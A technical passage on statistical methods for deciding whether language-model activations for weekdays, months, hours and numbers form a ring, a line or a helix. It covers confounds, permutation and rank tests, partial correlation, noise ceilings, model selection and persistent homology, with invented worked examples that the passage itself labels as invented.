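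Tiblias and colleagues used shuffled labels to check supervised multidimensional scaling, their method of fitting a projection to a predicted shape. In Qwen2.5-3B, shuffling lowered the circle's score for dates from 2.93 to 0.86 (higher is better). It lowered the score for times of day only from 1.04 to 0.98, so a circle has little support there.

### Predicted matrices for other properties

Even a ring in the full set of distances may come from a related property. Kumar and colleagues tested this for quantities involved in two-digit addition and multiplication, such as carried digits. They removed the directions of related quantities from the activations and fitted the shapes again. In 81 per cent of 1,330 cases, the evidence for the shape relative to a simple curve did not rise, and they classed the shape as inherited. The result was nearly the same when they rescaled all activations to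 the same length. However, their rule counts a shape as inherited even if it loses only a little evidence, and some of the quantities depend entirely on others, so the figure is not an estimate for days or months.

The simplest precaution with distance matrices is to build a separate matrix for each related property. The table lists three and gives their Pearson correlations with the ring's arc matrix and with the matrix for the plain line, which starts on Monday, in January or at hour 0.

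| Property | Items | Predicted distance | Ring | Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Days | Edit distance between names | 0.21 | −0.21 |
| Token count | Hours 0 to 23, one token per digit | 0 if equal, 1 if different | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Number behind the name | Months | Steps round a ring of period 10 | 0.82 | 0.09 |

The spelling of the weekday names slightly favours the ring, largely because "Sunday" and "Monday" differ by only two letters. In the three models that Gupta and colleagues studied, each weekday name is a single token, so the names share no tokens, but their vectors may still reflect spelling. Token count is not a concern for these weekdays, but it is for hours written as numerals, because a model that uses one token per digit uses one token for hours before 10 and two for hours from 10 onwards.

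A month's number is the most serious confound in the table. *Arithmetic in the Wild* argues that Llama uses base-10 addition for calendar questions. If so, it has to treat January as 1 and December as 12. A ring of last digits puts December next to January, as the calendar does, but it also puts January (1) and November (11) on the same point, although they are two months apart. For hours, last digits make 3:00 close to 13:00, whereas a clock face makes it close to 15:00.

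For word frequency, the predicted distance between two names is the difference between the logarithms of their frequencies in a large body of text. Its correlation with the ring depends on the counts, so the researcher has to calculate it for the language and names in question. "May" and "March" need particular care because a raw count includes the verbs.

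## How high does the wrong shape score?

Even if the prompts are matched, spelling and word frequency have no effect, and the seven days form a perfect ring, a line hypothesis running from Monday to Sunday scores 0.47 by Pearson's correlation and 0.62 by Spearman's. Correlation is symmetric, so a ring hypothesis gets the same scores when the days lie on a line.

Both figures follow from this table, because each prediction depends only on how far apart two days are in the list.

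| Steps apart in the list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Line distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Ring (arc) distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The line distances average 8/3 over the 21 pairs of days, and the ring distances average 2. Monday and Tuesday are 1 apart on both, so the product of their deviations from these averages is (1 − 8/3) × (1 − 2), or 5/3. The 21 products add up to 12. The squared deviations add up to 46.67 for the line and 14 for the ring, so Pearson's correlation is 12/√(46.67 × 14) = 0.47.

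For Spearman's correlation, the line's distances get the ranks 3.5, 9, 13.5, 17, 19.5 and 21. The ring has seven pairs at each of its three distances, which get the ranks 4, 11 and 18. Putting these ranks into the same formula gives 441/√(735 × 686) = 0.62.

The overlap is larger for longer cycles:

| Concept | Items | Pairs | Wrap-around pairs | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 7 | 21 | 6 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
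| Digits | 10 | 45 | 10 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Months | 12 | 66 | 15 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Hours | 24 | 276 | 66 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Very long cycle | – | – | a quarter | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The limits in the last row are exactly √(3/8) and 3/4. A straight line of hours would produce a Spearman correlation of 0.7 for a 24-hour ring, so that score is not good evidence of a ring.

The wrong shape scores high because most of the wrap-around pairs, the only pairs on which the two shapes differ, don't lower the correlation. Friday and Monday are 4 steps apart on the line and 3 on the ring, and both distances are above average, so the pair raises the correlation. Among the days, only the Monday and Sunday pair lowers it. Multiplying that pair's deviations from the average line and ring distances gives −3.33, while the same products for the other twenty pairs total +15.33.

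Using chords instead of arcs for the ring raises its Pearson score for days from 0.47 to 0.48 and leaves its Spearman score unchanged. Compressing the line raises the ring's Pearson score much more. If the days lie on a saturating line whose similarity halves at each step, the ring scores 0.76 and the plain line scores 0.90. The ring scores this high because distances on a saturating line hardly grow after the first few steps. Compression doesn't affect ranks, so the ring's Spearman score is still 0.62.

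The ring and the line can both score well on a helix, though both are wrong. For the digits 0 to 9 on a noiseless helix with a radius of 1 and a slope of 0.2, the ring's arc matrix scores 0.88 and the plain line scores 0.83. If the digits formed a perfect ring or a perfect line, the matching shape would score close to 1 and the other about 0.51. Two similarly high scores therefore suggest a shape in between, such as a helix or a bent line.

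Some studies can avoid the overlap between ring and line predictions by choosing suitable stimuli. *Mapping the dynamics of visual feature coding* compared brain responses to 256 images that varied in orientation, contrast, colour and spatial frequency. It predicted a ring for orientation, since a tilt of 180 degrees looks the same as no tilt, and lines for the other three. The ring matrix had a correlation of only −0.008 with the others, because the images combined different orientations with different contrasts. Different prompts cannot make the two predictions less alike for weekdays, because the ring and the line describe the same seven items in the same order.

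The same problem arises with scores other than correlations. Tiblias and colleagues scored several shapes for calendar dates in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the negative logarithm of stress, where higher is better. The circle scored 2.21, the line 1.73 and equidistant clusters 0.46. They suggest that more than one shape often scores well because models may hold several valid representations at once. The line's good score is weak evidence for a second representation, because a line fitted by their method would score about 1.34 (assuming natural logarithms) even if the activations formed a perfect circle and nothing else.

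### What the residuals look like

A residual is the measured distance minus the predicted one. Before subtracting, the researcher has to rescale the prediction to match the measurements, usually by choosing the multiplier and constant that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. *Linear and Circular Unidimensional Scaling for Symmetrical Proximity Matrices* (Hubert, 1997) similarly uses least squares to fit objects to either a line or a closed circle, but it also lets the positions of the objects vary.

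These are the residuals when each shape is fitted to the other, with arc distances for the ring:

| Steps apart in the list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line fitted to a true ring | −0.57 | 0.17 | 0.91 | 0.66 | −0.60 | −1.86 |
| Ring fitted to a true line | −0.81 | −0.67 | −0.52 | 0.48 | 2.33 | 4.19 |

In a matrix of residuals (observed minus predicted distance) that starts with Monday, the days furthest apart in list order meet in the top right and bottom left corners. A line fitted to a ring predicts distances that are too large there, so the corners are strongly negative, while a ring fitted to a line predicts distances that are too small, so they are strongly positive. The sign in the corners is more informative than the correlation because it shows whether the wrong shape overestimates or underestimates those distances.

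When a ring is fitted to a helix, the residual grows with separation, and squared distances show this best. For the numbers 0 to 19 on a helix with a radius of 1, a slope of 0.1 and a period of 10, the residual after fitting a ring's squared chords rises from −0.66 at one step to 0.34 at ten and 2.94 at nineteen, without ever falling. Plain distances can hide the trend. The helix's distance exceeds the ring's by 1.00 at ten steps but by only 0.50 at fifteen, because numbers fifteen steps apart are also on opposite sides of the ring, and the distances across the ring and along the helix's axis combine by Pythagoras's theorem.

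A ring with the wrong period leaves stripes in the residuals parallel to the diagonal. Suppose a researcher predicts a 24-hour ring, but the model represents only an hour's position on a clock face, so 3:00 and 15:00 coincide. The score on squared chords is −0.10. The fitted residual is about −2.0 for hours one apart, +1.9 for hours six apart, −1.9 for hours twelve apart and +1.9 for hours eighteen apart. The true period is twelve hours, the distance from the diagonal to the most negative stripe away from the edges of the pattern.

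If the items are equidistant except for noise, the scores for both shapes scatter around zero, but with only 21 pairs either score could easily reach 0.2 or 0.3 by chance. Random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly equidistant. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives that random noise has the same expected squared distance for every pair, and that the actual distances vary less, relative to their size, as the number of dimensions grows.

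That study compares distance matrices by cosine similarity, as does *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020). Unlike Pearson's correlation, cosine similarity doesn't subtract the average distance first. The distance matrix of seven equidistant days would have a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the ring's arc matrix and 0.87 with the matrix for a line from Monday to Sunday. A researcher who used cosine similarity on ordinary distances could therefore mistake days with no order for a close fit to a ring.

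### Moving the cut

Scoring the line with each of the seven days as its start helps distinguish a line from a ring, because all seven scores are equal if the days form a perfect ring, but one is clearly higher if they form a true line.

| First day of the predicted line | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days on a perfect ring | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
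| Days on a plain line from Monday | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Days on a saturating line from Monday | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

The ring scored 0.76 on this same saturating line. The cut diagnostic works well on it, because Monday still scores far better than any other starting day.

Work on seriation, the problem of ordering objects from their pairwise similarities alone, makes the same distinction. In a Robinson matrix, similarity falls steadily with distance from the diagonal, as it does for items listed in order along a line. *Active Seriation* (2026) notes that a shuffled matrix of this kind has exactly two correct orders, one the reverse of the other, so the matrix determines which two items are the ends. *An Optimal Algorithm for Strict Circular Seriation* (2021) studies the circular version, in which the distances in each row rise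 to a maximum and then fall. The order around the circle can also be recovered, but the list can begin with any item because a circle has no ends.

The researcher can also look for this pattern in a single row. If the days lie on a line that starts at Monday, Monday's distances to the other days rise all the way to Sunday, whether the line is plain or saturating. On a ring, they rise until Thursday, stay level to Friday and then fall. But one row contains only six distances, so a little noise can create or hide a fall.

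Noise also affects the comparison of cuts. Moving the cut from between Sunday and Monday to between Monday and Tuesday changes the line's predicted distance between Monday and Tuesday from 1 to 6. If noise puts those two centroids unusually far apart, that one pair can raise the Tuesday-first line's score a lot. A single cut that scores somewhat higher than the rest is therefore poor evidence for a line. On a true line, the best cut should score well above the others, and the cuts one day either side of it should come next.

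### Comparing the two scores

If a line scores 0.47, the days could form a perfect ring, or they could lie on a line with noise that has about three and a half times the variance of the true distances. The ring's score would distinguish these cases, because it would be 1 for the perfect ring and only about 0.22 for the noisy line.

In general, write each measured distance as a true distance t plus an error e. Its correlation with a prediction P is

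cov(t + e, P) / (sd(t + e) · sd(P))

where cov is the covariance and sd the standard deviation. If the errors are unrelated to the prediction, then on average e adds nothing to the covariance in the numerator. It still increases the spread of the measured distances in the denominator. The expected score is therefore roughly the noiseless score multiplied by sd(t)/sd(t + e), and this factor is the same for the ring and the line. If the errors vary as much as the true distances, for example, the factor is 0.71. On a true ring of days, the ring's expected score then falls from 1 to 0.71 and the line's from 0.47 to 0.33.

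The ratio of the two scores is thus more informative than either score alone. Dividing the line's score by the ring's should give about 0.47 if the days form a ring and about 2.13 if they lie on a line. The ratio is useless when both scores are close to zero, because small chance correlations can then give it almost any value.

Compression also lowers the ratio, from 2.13 on a plain line to 1.19 (0.90/0.76) on the saturating line. A ratio slightly above 1 could therefore come from a clean but bent line or from a mixture of a ring and a line. Spearman scores avoid this problem in noiseless data, but noise does not reduce them all by exactly the same factor.

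The errors may also be related to the predictions. As *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* explains, two identical patterns appear some distance apart if each is measured with noise. If all the centroids are equally noisy, this only adds a constant to the expected squared distances. But if some are noisier than others, the noise distorts the shape.

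For example, suppose the days have the arc distances of a perfect weekly ring, but Sunday's centroid comes from so few prompts that noise adds 1 to each of its six distances. The ring's score falls to 0.88 and the line's rises from 0.47 to 0.58, so the ratio becomes 0.67. The line's score rises because Sunday is at the end of the line, as with the displaced weekend.

Using the same number of prompts for each day reduces this problem. Researchers can also use cross-validated distances, which *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2021) describes as unbiased by noise. For example, they can split the prompts into two halves, compute the vector from Monday's centroid to Tuesday's in each half, and take the inner product of the two vectors. If the noise in the two halves is independent, it averages out, and the inner product estimates the squared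 distance. When the true distance is zero, the estimates fall on both sides of zero.

### A noisy week, from matrix to verdict

The following data are invented. Suppose a researcher has averaged the activations for each day over matched prompts and measured these Euclidean distances:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon | 0 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
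| Tue | 7 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Wed | 9 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Thu | 11 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| Fri | 10 | 12 | 11 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Sat | 10 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Sun | 9 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 7 | 0 |

Neighbouring days are between 7 and 10 apart, which is somewhat more uneven than in real data. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues found angles of 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring weekday centroids, where even spacing would give 51. On a circle, the widest of those angles gives a distance about a third longer than the narrowest.

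The 21 distances average 10, and their squared deviations sum to 50. Multiplying each deviation by the ring's deviation for the same pair and adding the products gives 21, so the ring's Pearson score is 21/√(50 × 14) = 0.79. The same sum for the line from Monday to Sunday is 23, so the line's Pearson score is 23/√(50 × 46.67) = 0.48. The Spearman scores are 0.80 for the ring and 0.56 for the line.

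The line scores 0.48, which is what it would score on a perfect ring, so this score is not evidence for a line. The ratio of the line's Pearson score to the ring's is 0.60, much closer to the 0.47 expected for a ring than to the 2.13 expected for a plain line, and well below the 1.19 expected for a saturating line.

The least-squares fit for the ring predicts distances of 8.5, 10 and 11.5 for days one, two and three steps apart. The line's fit starts at 9.18 for neighbours in the list and adds 0.49 for each further step. Averaging the pairs at each separation gives:

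| Steps apart in the list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average measured distance | 8.33 | 10.00 | 11.50 | 11.33 | 10.50 | 9.00 |
| Residual from the line | −0.85 | 0.33 | 1.34 | 0.68 | −0.65 | −2.64 |
| Residual from the ring | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.17 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The line's residuals have the same sequence of signs as those of a line fitted to a perfect ring. They are most negative for Monday and Sunday, where the line predicts a distance of 11.64 and the measured distance is 9. The ring's residuals are small, although slightly positive for the largest separations. Even a saturating line cannot explain why the average distance falls from 11.33 to 10.50 and then to 9.00 over the wrap-around pairs.

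The seven cuts are less tidy:

| First day of the predicted line | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson score | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The best-scoring line runs from Thursday to Wednesday, mainly because those two days are 10 apart, a large distance for neighbours. But Saturday and Monday come next, whereas on a true line starting on Thursday it would be Wednesday and Friday. If the days lay on such a line and noise had lowered its score to 0.60, the ring should score only about 0.28, but it scores 0.79.

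The ring therefore fits best of the shapes considered, but the result depends heavily on a few distances. If Monday and Sunday had been 11 apart instead of 9, the ring's score would have fallen to 0.72 and the Monday-first line's score would have risen to 0.62. A careful researcher would report a noisy ring, check the Monday–Sunday distance on new prompts, and test whether the gap between the two scores could be due to chance.

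## Which scores and tests can separate a ring, a line and a helix?

The permutation test that researchers usually use to check a score can't separate the right shape from a wrong one. Suppose the seven days form a perfect ring and a researcher tests a line from Monday to Sunday, which scores 0.47. Of the 5,040 possible orders of the days, 224 score exactly as high and none scores higher. The p-value is 224/5,040, or 0.044, so the wrong shape passes at the usual threshold of 0.05.

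The 224 orders come from starting with any day and repeatedly adding the next day on either side of the ring, as in Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. More items make the false result look more convincing. If twelve months form a perfect ring, testing for a line from January to December gives a p-value of about 0.00003. Testing for a ring when the items form a perfect line gives the same p-values.

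### What label shuffling can show

A low p-value shows only that the labels matter. For days, the lowest possible p-value is 1 in 360 (about 0.003) for a ring and 1 in 2,520 (about 0.0004) for a line, so a line can get a lower p-value than a ring without fitting better.

In the invented noisy week, the calendar ring scores 0.79 and the best of the other 359 rings scores 0.72, so the p-value is as low as it can be. With so few rings, a researcher can try them all. *Context Is King* instead drew 2,000 random shuffles for each order it tested. Between five and six of those should match the correct ring by chance, because that ring has 14 equivalent versions. The paper's highest p-value for seven items was 0.008, or about 15 draws, so a few other orders probably fitted at least as well.

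Psychologists have used a similar test since 1987, when Hubert and Arabie proposed a randomization test. It counts how many predictions of the form "this pair is closer than that pair" hold in the data, then compares the count with those from random relabellings. *RANDALL*, which describes a program for running the test, recommends it for circular models of colour perception, vocational interests and interpersonal behaviour. Six types of vocational interest arranged in a circle give 72 such predictions, as *An examination of gender imbalance in Scottish adolescents’ vocational interests* explains. Neighbouring types should correlate more strongly than types two steps apart, which should correlate more strongly than opposite types.

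A ring of seven days implies 147 predictions of this kind. The noisy week meets 124 of them, violates 7 and has ties on the other 16. A perfect line from Monday to Sunday would meet 119, so meeting 124 is not strong support for a ring.

A ring-like pattern in the averages can also fail the randomization test. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Occupational Profiling* used language models to rate 1,636 Chinese occupations on the six interest types. On average, neighbouring types correlated most strongly and opposite types least, as expected if the types form a circle. But the test gave a p-value of 0.136, and the study concluded that the averages could not outweigh that result.

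*An Optimal Algorithm for Strict Circular Seriation* requires each row of distances to have a single peak. Checking this doesn't require an exact template. In the noisy week, every day passes except Friday and Saturday. Every day on a perfect line also passes, so this check can support a circular order but can't show that the circle is closed.

Schütt and colleagues use the term "single-model-significance fallacy" for treating a significant score as evidence for a particular theory. They note that even very different representations tend to have positively correlated distances, because very similar stimuli are usually close together in all of them.

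### Tied predictions

The ring predicts only three distances for the days, with seven pairs at each. Rank measures differ in how they treat these ties.

With 21 distances, Kendall's tau-a makes 210 comparisons and divides the agreements minus the disagreements by 210. In the ring's matrix, 63 of these comparisons are ties, so even a perfect ring scores only 147/210, or 0.70, against its own matrix. The line's matrix scores 0.43 on the same ring. A perfect line scores 0.83 against its own matrix, so a tau-a of 0.70 would be mediocre for a line.

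Spearman's correlation removes this handicap by dividing by the spread of the predicted ranks, which is smaller when there are many ties. This can raise the score of a theory that makes vague predictions. In a simulation by Nili and colleagues, tau-a was highest for the matrix that had generated the data, while Spearman's correlation was significantly higher for two cruder matrices that only sorted the stimuli into categories.

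Schütt and colleagues now prefer rho-a, the average Spearman correlation over all ways of breaking the ties. They find it performs about as well as tau-a and is faster to compute, though speed hardly matters for 21 distances.

The choice of score makes little difference when comparing a ring with a line. If the measured distances have no ties, Spearman's score is 6 per cent higher than rho-a for the ring, 2 per cent higher for the line, and 15 per cent higher for the matrix that only separates weekdays from weekends. Tau-a or rho-a is therefore safer when the hypotheses being compared include a categorical one.

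### The difference between two scores

The most direct comparison subtracts one score from the other:

Δ = r(measured, ring) − r(measured, line)

*Context Is King* calls this difference dRSA and computes it with Spearman's correlation. A positive value favours the ring, but the difference can't get large because the two predictions overlap. For seven days, a perfect ring gives 0.53 with Pearson's correlation and 0.38 with Spearman's. The noisy week gives 0.32 with Pearson's. Noise shrinks both scores and their difference, so a small positive value could come from a noisy ring or from a shape between a ring and a line.

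The null hypothesis for comparing two shapes should be that both fit equally well. Label shuffling is the wrong test for this because it simulates data unrelated to either shape. Nili and colleagues recommend computing the difference in fit separately for at least 12 people, or at least 12 independent measurements of one person, and testing whether it is consistently above zero. For a language model, a researcher could split 240 contexts into 12 groups of 20, build a measured matrix from each group, and apply a signed-rank test to the 12 differences. A clear result should hold for new prompts of the same kind, but might not hold for another model.

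Alternatively, the researcher can bootstrap by drawing as many contexts as there were originally, with replacement, recomputing the centroids and the difference, and repeating this many times. Matched versions of a context should stay together, so that each draw includes all seven days. Resampling adds noise to the sampling noise already in the centroids, so on average the distances are too large and the scores too low.

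Resampling the concepts as well as the prompts makes sense only if there are concepts beyond those tested to generalise to. Schütt and colleagues give the example of a study of finger movements that included all five fingers. The seven days are also a complete set. Bootstrapping them would also work badly, because a sample of seven drawn with replacement contains only 4.6 different days on average. If a sample contained only Monday to Thursday, the ring and the line would make identical predictions.

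Leaving out one day at a time is a simpler way to see how much the result depends on each day. Without Sunday, the difference in the noisy week falls from 0.32 to 0.18. Most of the fall comes from losing wrap-around pairs, since even a perfect ring would give only 0.21 without Sunday.

With numbers, researchers usually test a selection and draw conclusions about numbers in general. In simulations by Schütt and colleagues, tests that ignored the random choice of stimuli wrongly indicated a difference in up to 60 per cent of cases. Bootstrapping the stimuli prevented this but overestimated the uncertainty when there were fewer than about 40 stimuli. A bootstrapped comparison of helices and lines on 20 numbers could therefore miss a real difference.

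### Controlling for the other shape

Partial correlation measures how well the ring fits once the part that it shares with the line is removed. Write r_DR for the ring's score, r_DL for the line's and r_RL for the correlation between the two predictions. The ring's partial correlation is

(r_DR − r_DL · r_RL) / √((1 − r_DL²)(1 − r_RL²))

In the noisy week, these three numbers are 0.79, 0.48 and 0.47, so the ring's partial correlation is 0.73. With the two shapes swapped, the line's partial correlation is 0.19, so most of the line's score came from its overlap with the ring.

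We can answer the same question in units of distance by regressing the measured distances on both matrices at once. The fitted distance increases by 1.38 for each step round the ring and by 0.14 for each step along the list. The ring alone explains 63 per cent of the variance and the line alone explains 23 per cent. Together they explain 64 per cent, so the line adds almost nothing to what the ring explains.

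Both methods can fail badly if the true line is bent. The saturating line from earlier sections, on which similarity halves at each step, contains no ring. Yet the ring has a partial correlation of 0.89 after controlling for the plain line, whose own partial correlation is 0.95. A researcher might conclude that the model has both a ring and a line, when the ring matrix is only accounting for the bend that the plain line misses. Using ranks avoids this error because the bend doesn't change them. A researcher who wants to keep the actual distances should include the saturating line among the predictions.

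Shuffling labels doesn't give a proper p-value for a partial correlation either, because it destroys the line's relation to the data as well as the ring's. The partial correlation is meant to test whether the ring adds anything when the line's relation is intact.

### Testing only the pairs that disagree

A more focused test uses only the wrap-around pairs. There are six for the days: Monday–Friday, Tuesday–Saturday, Wednesday–Sunday, Monday–Saturday, Tuesday–Sunday and Monday–Sunday. For these pairs, the ring distance is 7 minus the line distance, so the line's score is always the ring's score with the opposite sign.

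The ring's score on these pairs in the noisy week is a correlation of 0.74. That is large, but there are only six pairs, and Monday and Sunday each appear in three of them. Even if the pairs were independent, the correlation would have to reach about 0.81 to be significant at the 5 per cent level in a standard test. Months and hours have more of these pairs, so they give a stronger test.

The test also works only if the researcher has cut the list in the right place. On a line from Thursday to Wednesday, Sunday and Monday are neighbours, and the six distances listed above are the same as on a ring. The researcher has to repeat the test for all seven cuts to rule out such a line.

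The closure ratio narrows the comparison to a single pair. *Context Is King* defines it as the distance between the last and first items relative to that of typical adjacent pairs, and adapts it from the work on horseshoes by Diaconis and colleagues:

closure ratio = D(last, first) / typical D(neighbours)

The distance between the last and first items, divided by the typical distance between other neighbours, is about 1 for a closed ring and much larger for an open line. In the noisy week, Sunday and Monday are 9 apart and the other neighbouring days are 8.33 apart on average, so the ratio is 1.08. If Sunday and Monday were 11 apart, it would be 1.32. Uneven spacing can also raise the ratio on a closed ring. The widest gap that Gupta and colleagues found between neighbouring weekdays was 60 degrees. If that gap fell between the last and first days of an otherwise even ring, the ratio would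 be about 1.18.

The same study also uses effective dimension, which doesn't depend on the order of the items. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, it is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

*Context Is King* treats a value near 1 as a line and values of 2 or more as a ring. But a bent line also spreads over many components. The table gives all four measures for several arrangements of the days, using Pearson's correlation for the first two and chord distances for the perfect ring.

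| Arrangement | Ring score minus line score | Ring score on wrap-around pairs | Closure ratio | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ring | 0.51 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| Plain line | −0.53 | −1.00 | 6.00 | 1.0 |
| Saturating line | −0.14 | −0.98 | 1.40 | 4.5 |
| Equidistant days | undefined | undefined | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| Noisy week | 0.32 | 0.74 | 1.08 | 3.9 |

Effective dimension separates a straight line from the other shapes, but a saturating line scores 4.5, which is farther from the straight line's value than a perfect ring's score is. The closure ratio is 1 for equidistant days, which have no order, so it means little unless another test has shown that neighbouring days are closer together than the rest. The correlation over wrap-around pairs separates the ring from both lines, but on the saturating line the distances between those pairs differ by only about 2 per cent,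 so a little noise would make the correlation meaningless.

### How high could any shape score?

Noise limits the score of even the correct matrix. Nili and colleagues define the noise ceiling as the expected score of the unknown true matrix, and they estimate a lower and an upper bound for it. For the upper bound, they correlate each participant's measured matrix with the average of all participants' matrices. This overestimates the ceiling because the average includes that participant's own noise. For the lower bound, they leave that participant out of the average. With a language model, groups of prompts can take the place of participants.

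With a single measured matrix, a researcher can split the prompts in half and correlate the two resulting matrices. If that correlation is r and the noise in the halves is independent, the ceiling for the matrix built from all the prompts is roughly

√(2r / (1 + r))

If the halves correlate at 0.5, the ceiling is 0.82, so the noisy week's ring score of 0.79 is close to the best any shape could get. If they correlate at 0.95, the ceiling is 0.99, and the ring misses a good deal of structure that would recur in new prompts.

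Such a gap doesn't show what is missing, which could be a displaced weekend, a second harmonic or the spelling of the names. With enough prompts, the ceiling approaches 1 and every simple shape falls short of it, because the activations for weekdays are unlikely to match any of them exactly. The ceiling is most useful for deciding whether to collect more prompts or look for a better hypothesis.

### The helix always fits at least as well

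A helix with one period has the squared distances

D² = c + 4r² sin²(π(i − j)/T) + a²(i − j)²

This is the earlier formula with a constant c added for whatever makes each item distinct. A ring has a slope a of 0 and a line has a radius r of 0, so both are special cases of the helix. With fitted weights, the helix fits at least as well as either one, because the unneeded weight can be zero.

Unsquared distances don't add up the way squared distances do, so the regression above on arcs and list steps is a useful summary but doesn't describe an actual arrangement of points.

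The ring explains 64.5 per cent of the variance in the noisy week's squared distances. The helix explains 65.4 per cent, with an estimated slope of 0.13 times the radius. These results don't justify reporting a helix of days, because even when the true slope is zero, noise pushes the estimate above zero about half the time, and the helix then fits slightly better than the ring.

The quickest correction is to penalize extra weights. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is n ln(E/n) + 2k, where n is the number of distances, E the sum of squared errors and k the number of fitted weights. Adding the slope lowers the first term by 0.55 and raises the second by 2, so the ring has the lower, and therefore better, AIC. The Bayesian information criterion replaces 2k with k ln n, which raises the penalty for the slope to 3.0. Both criteria assume independent errors, but the 21 distances share seven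 centroids, so they contain less information than 21 independent distances would. A slightly lower score for the helix under either criterion would therefore not be convincing.

The more reliable method is to split the concepts into groups, hold out each group once, fit the weights on the remaining concepts and score the prediction on the held-out ones. Only distances between two held-out concepts count, so short lists leave few distances to score. Schütt and colleagues set a minimum of six concepts and suggest two groups for small sets, three for 12 or more concepts, four for 24 or more and five for 40 or more, though they call these numbers ad hoc.

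| Concepts | Groups | Distances scored | All distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2 | 9 | 21 |
| 10 digits | 2 | 20 | 45 |
| 12 months | 3 | 18 | 66 |
| 24 hours | 4 | 60 | 276 |
| Numbers 0 to 99 | 5 | 950 | 4,950 |

The result depends on which concepts are held out. If the held-out days are Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, the ring and the line predict the same three distances. Seven days can be split into groups of three and four in only 35 ways, so a researcher can try every split and average the results.

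Holding out prompts instead of days keeps all 21 distances in the test, but it protects only against noise that varies from prompt to prompt. If Sunday's centroid is displaced for a reason unrelated to the calendar, the displacement appears in both halves of the prompts, so a helix whose slope fits it would also do better on the held-out half.

Extra periods also risk overfitting. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix for numbers has periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so its distance formula has six weights (four radii, a slope and a constant). The ten digits have only nine possible separations, so six weights could fit almost any smooth pattern of distances. An added period is therefore justified only if it improves predictions for held-out numbers. A researcher who picks the period from a Fourier spectrum must compute that spectrum using only the numbers kept for fitting.

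A researcher can also run a control that needs no penalty, by replacing the ring of period 10 with one of period 7, 9, 11 or 13 and comparing their held-out scores. All these versions have the same number of weights, so flexibility can't explain a clearly better score for period 10. For numbers from 0 to 99, an even harder test is to fit on 0 to 49 and score on 50 to 99, because a bent line that imitates the helix in one range is unlikely to match it in the other.

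### Testing the topology

If what matters is whether the ends of the list meet, it may seem better to ignore the exact distances and look only at which items are neighbours. Lin and Kriegeskorte developed topological representational similarity analysis partly for this purpose. It transforms each distance d using a lower threshold l and an upper threshold u:

- 0 if d is at most l
- (d − l)/(u − l) if d is between the thresholds
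- 1 if d is at least u

The idea is that differences among very small distances are mostly noise, while differences among very large ones matter little because the items are already easy to tell apart. Moving the thresholds closer together shifts the emphasis from geometry to topology. When they almost coincide, the matrix shows only which items are neighbours. The researcher then compares the transformed matrices in the usual way.

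This transformation makes a ring of days harder to tell from a line. If the thresholds keep only the links between neighbours, the two matrices differ only in the Monday–Sunday entry, and their Pearson correlation rises from 0.47 to 0.89. The transformation discards the evidence in the other five wrap-around pairs. Its advantage is that plain and saturating lines now look the same, so a bend can no longer be mistaken for a ring.

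The result also depends on the threshold. Linking all days at most 9 apart in the noisy week gives a triangle of Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, with a tail running from Monday through Sunday, Saturday and Thursday to Friday. The ring doesn't close because Wednesday and Thursday are 10 apart. Raising the threshold to 10 adds five links, including three between days that aren't consecutive.

Persistent homology uses every distance threshold instead of choosing one. It starts with unconnected points and raises the threshold, linking each pair of points once the threshold reaches the distance between them. Whenever three points are all linked to each other, it fills in the triangle between them. A loop appears when a chain of links closes around an unfilled hole, and disappears when triangles fill the hole. A plot called a barcode shows the range of thresholds over which each loop lasts. Loops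 that last over a wide range are more likely to reflect the real shape of the data.

For seven days on a perfect ring of radius 1, the loop appears at a distance of 0.87, when neighbouring days connect, and disappears at 1.95, when days three steps apart connect. A line, whether plain or saturating, never produces a loop, because loop formation depends only on the order of the distances.

The loop lasts over a narrower range of thresholds when there are fewer points. With 24 hours it would last from 0.26 to 1.73, so it would die at more than six times the threshold at which it was born. The factor is 3.3 with 12 months and only 2.2 with seven days. Noise narrows the range further. It delays the loop's last link, so the loop is born later, and it brings some distant points too close together, so the loop dies earlier. In the noisy week, the ring's fitted distances of 8.5, 10 and 11.5 would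 give a loop lasting from 8.5 to 11.5, but the actual loop is born at 10 and dies at 11.

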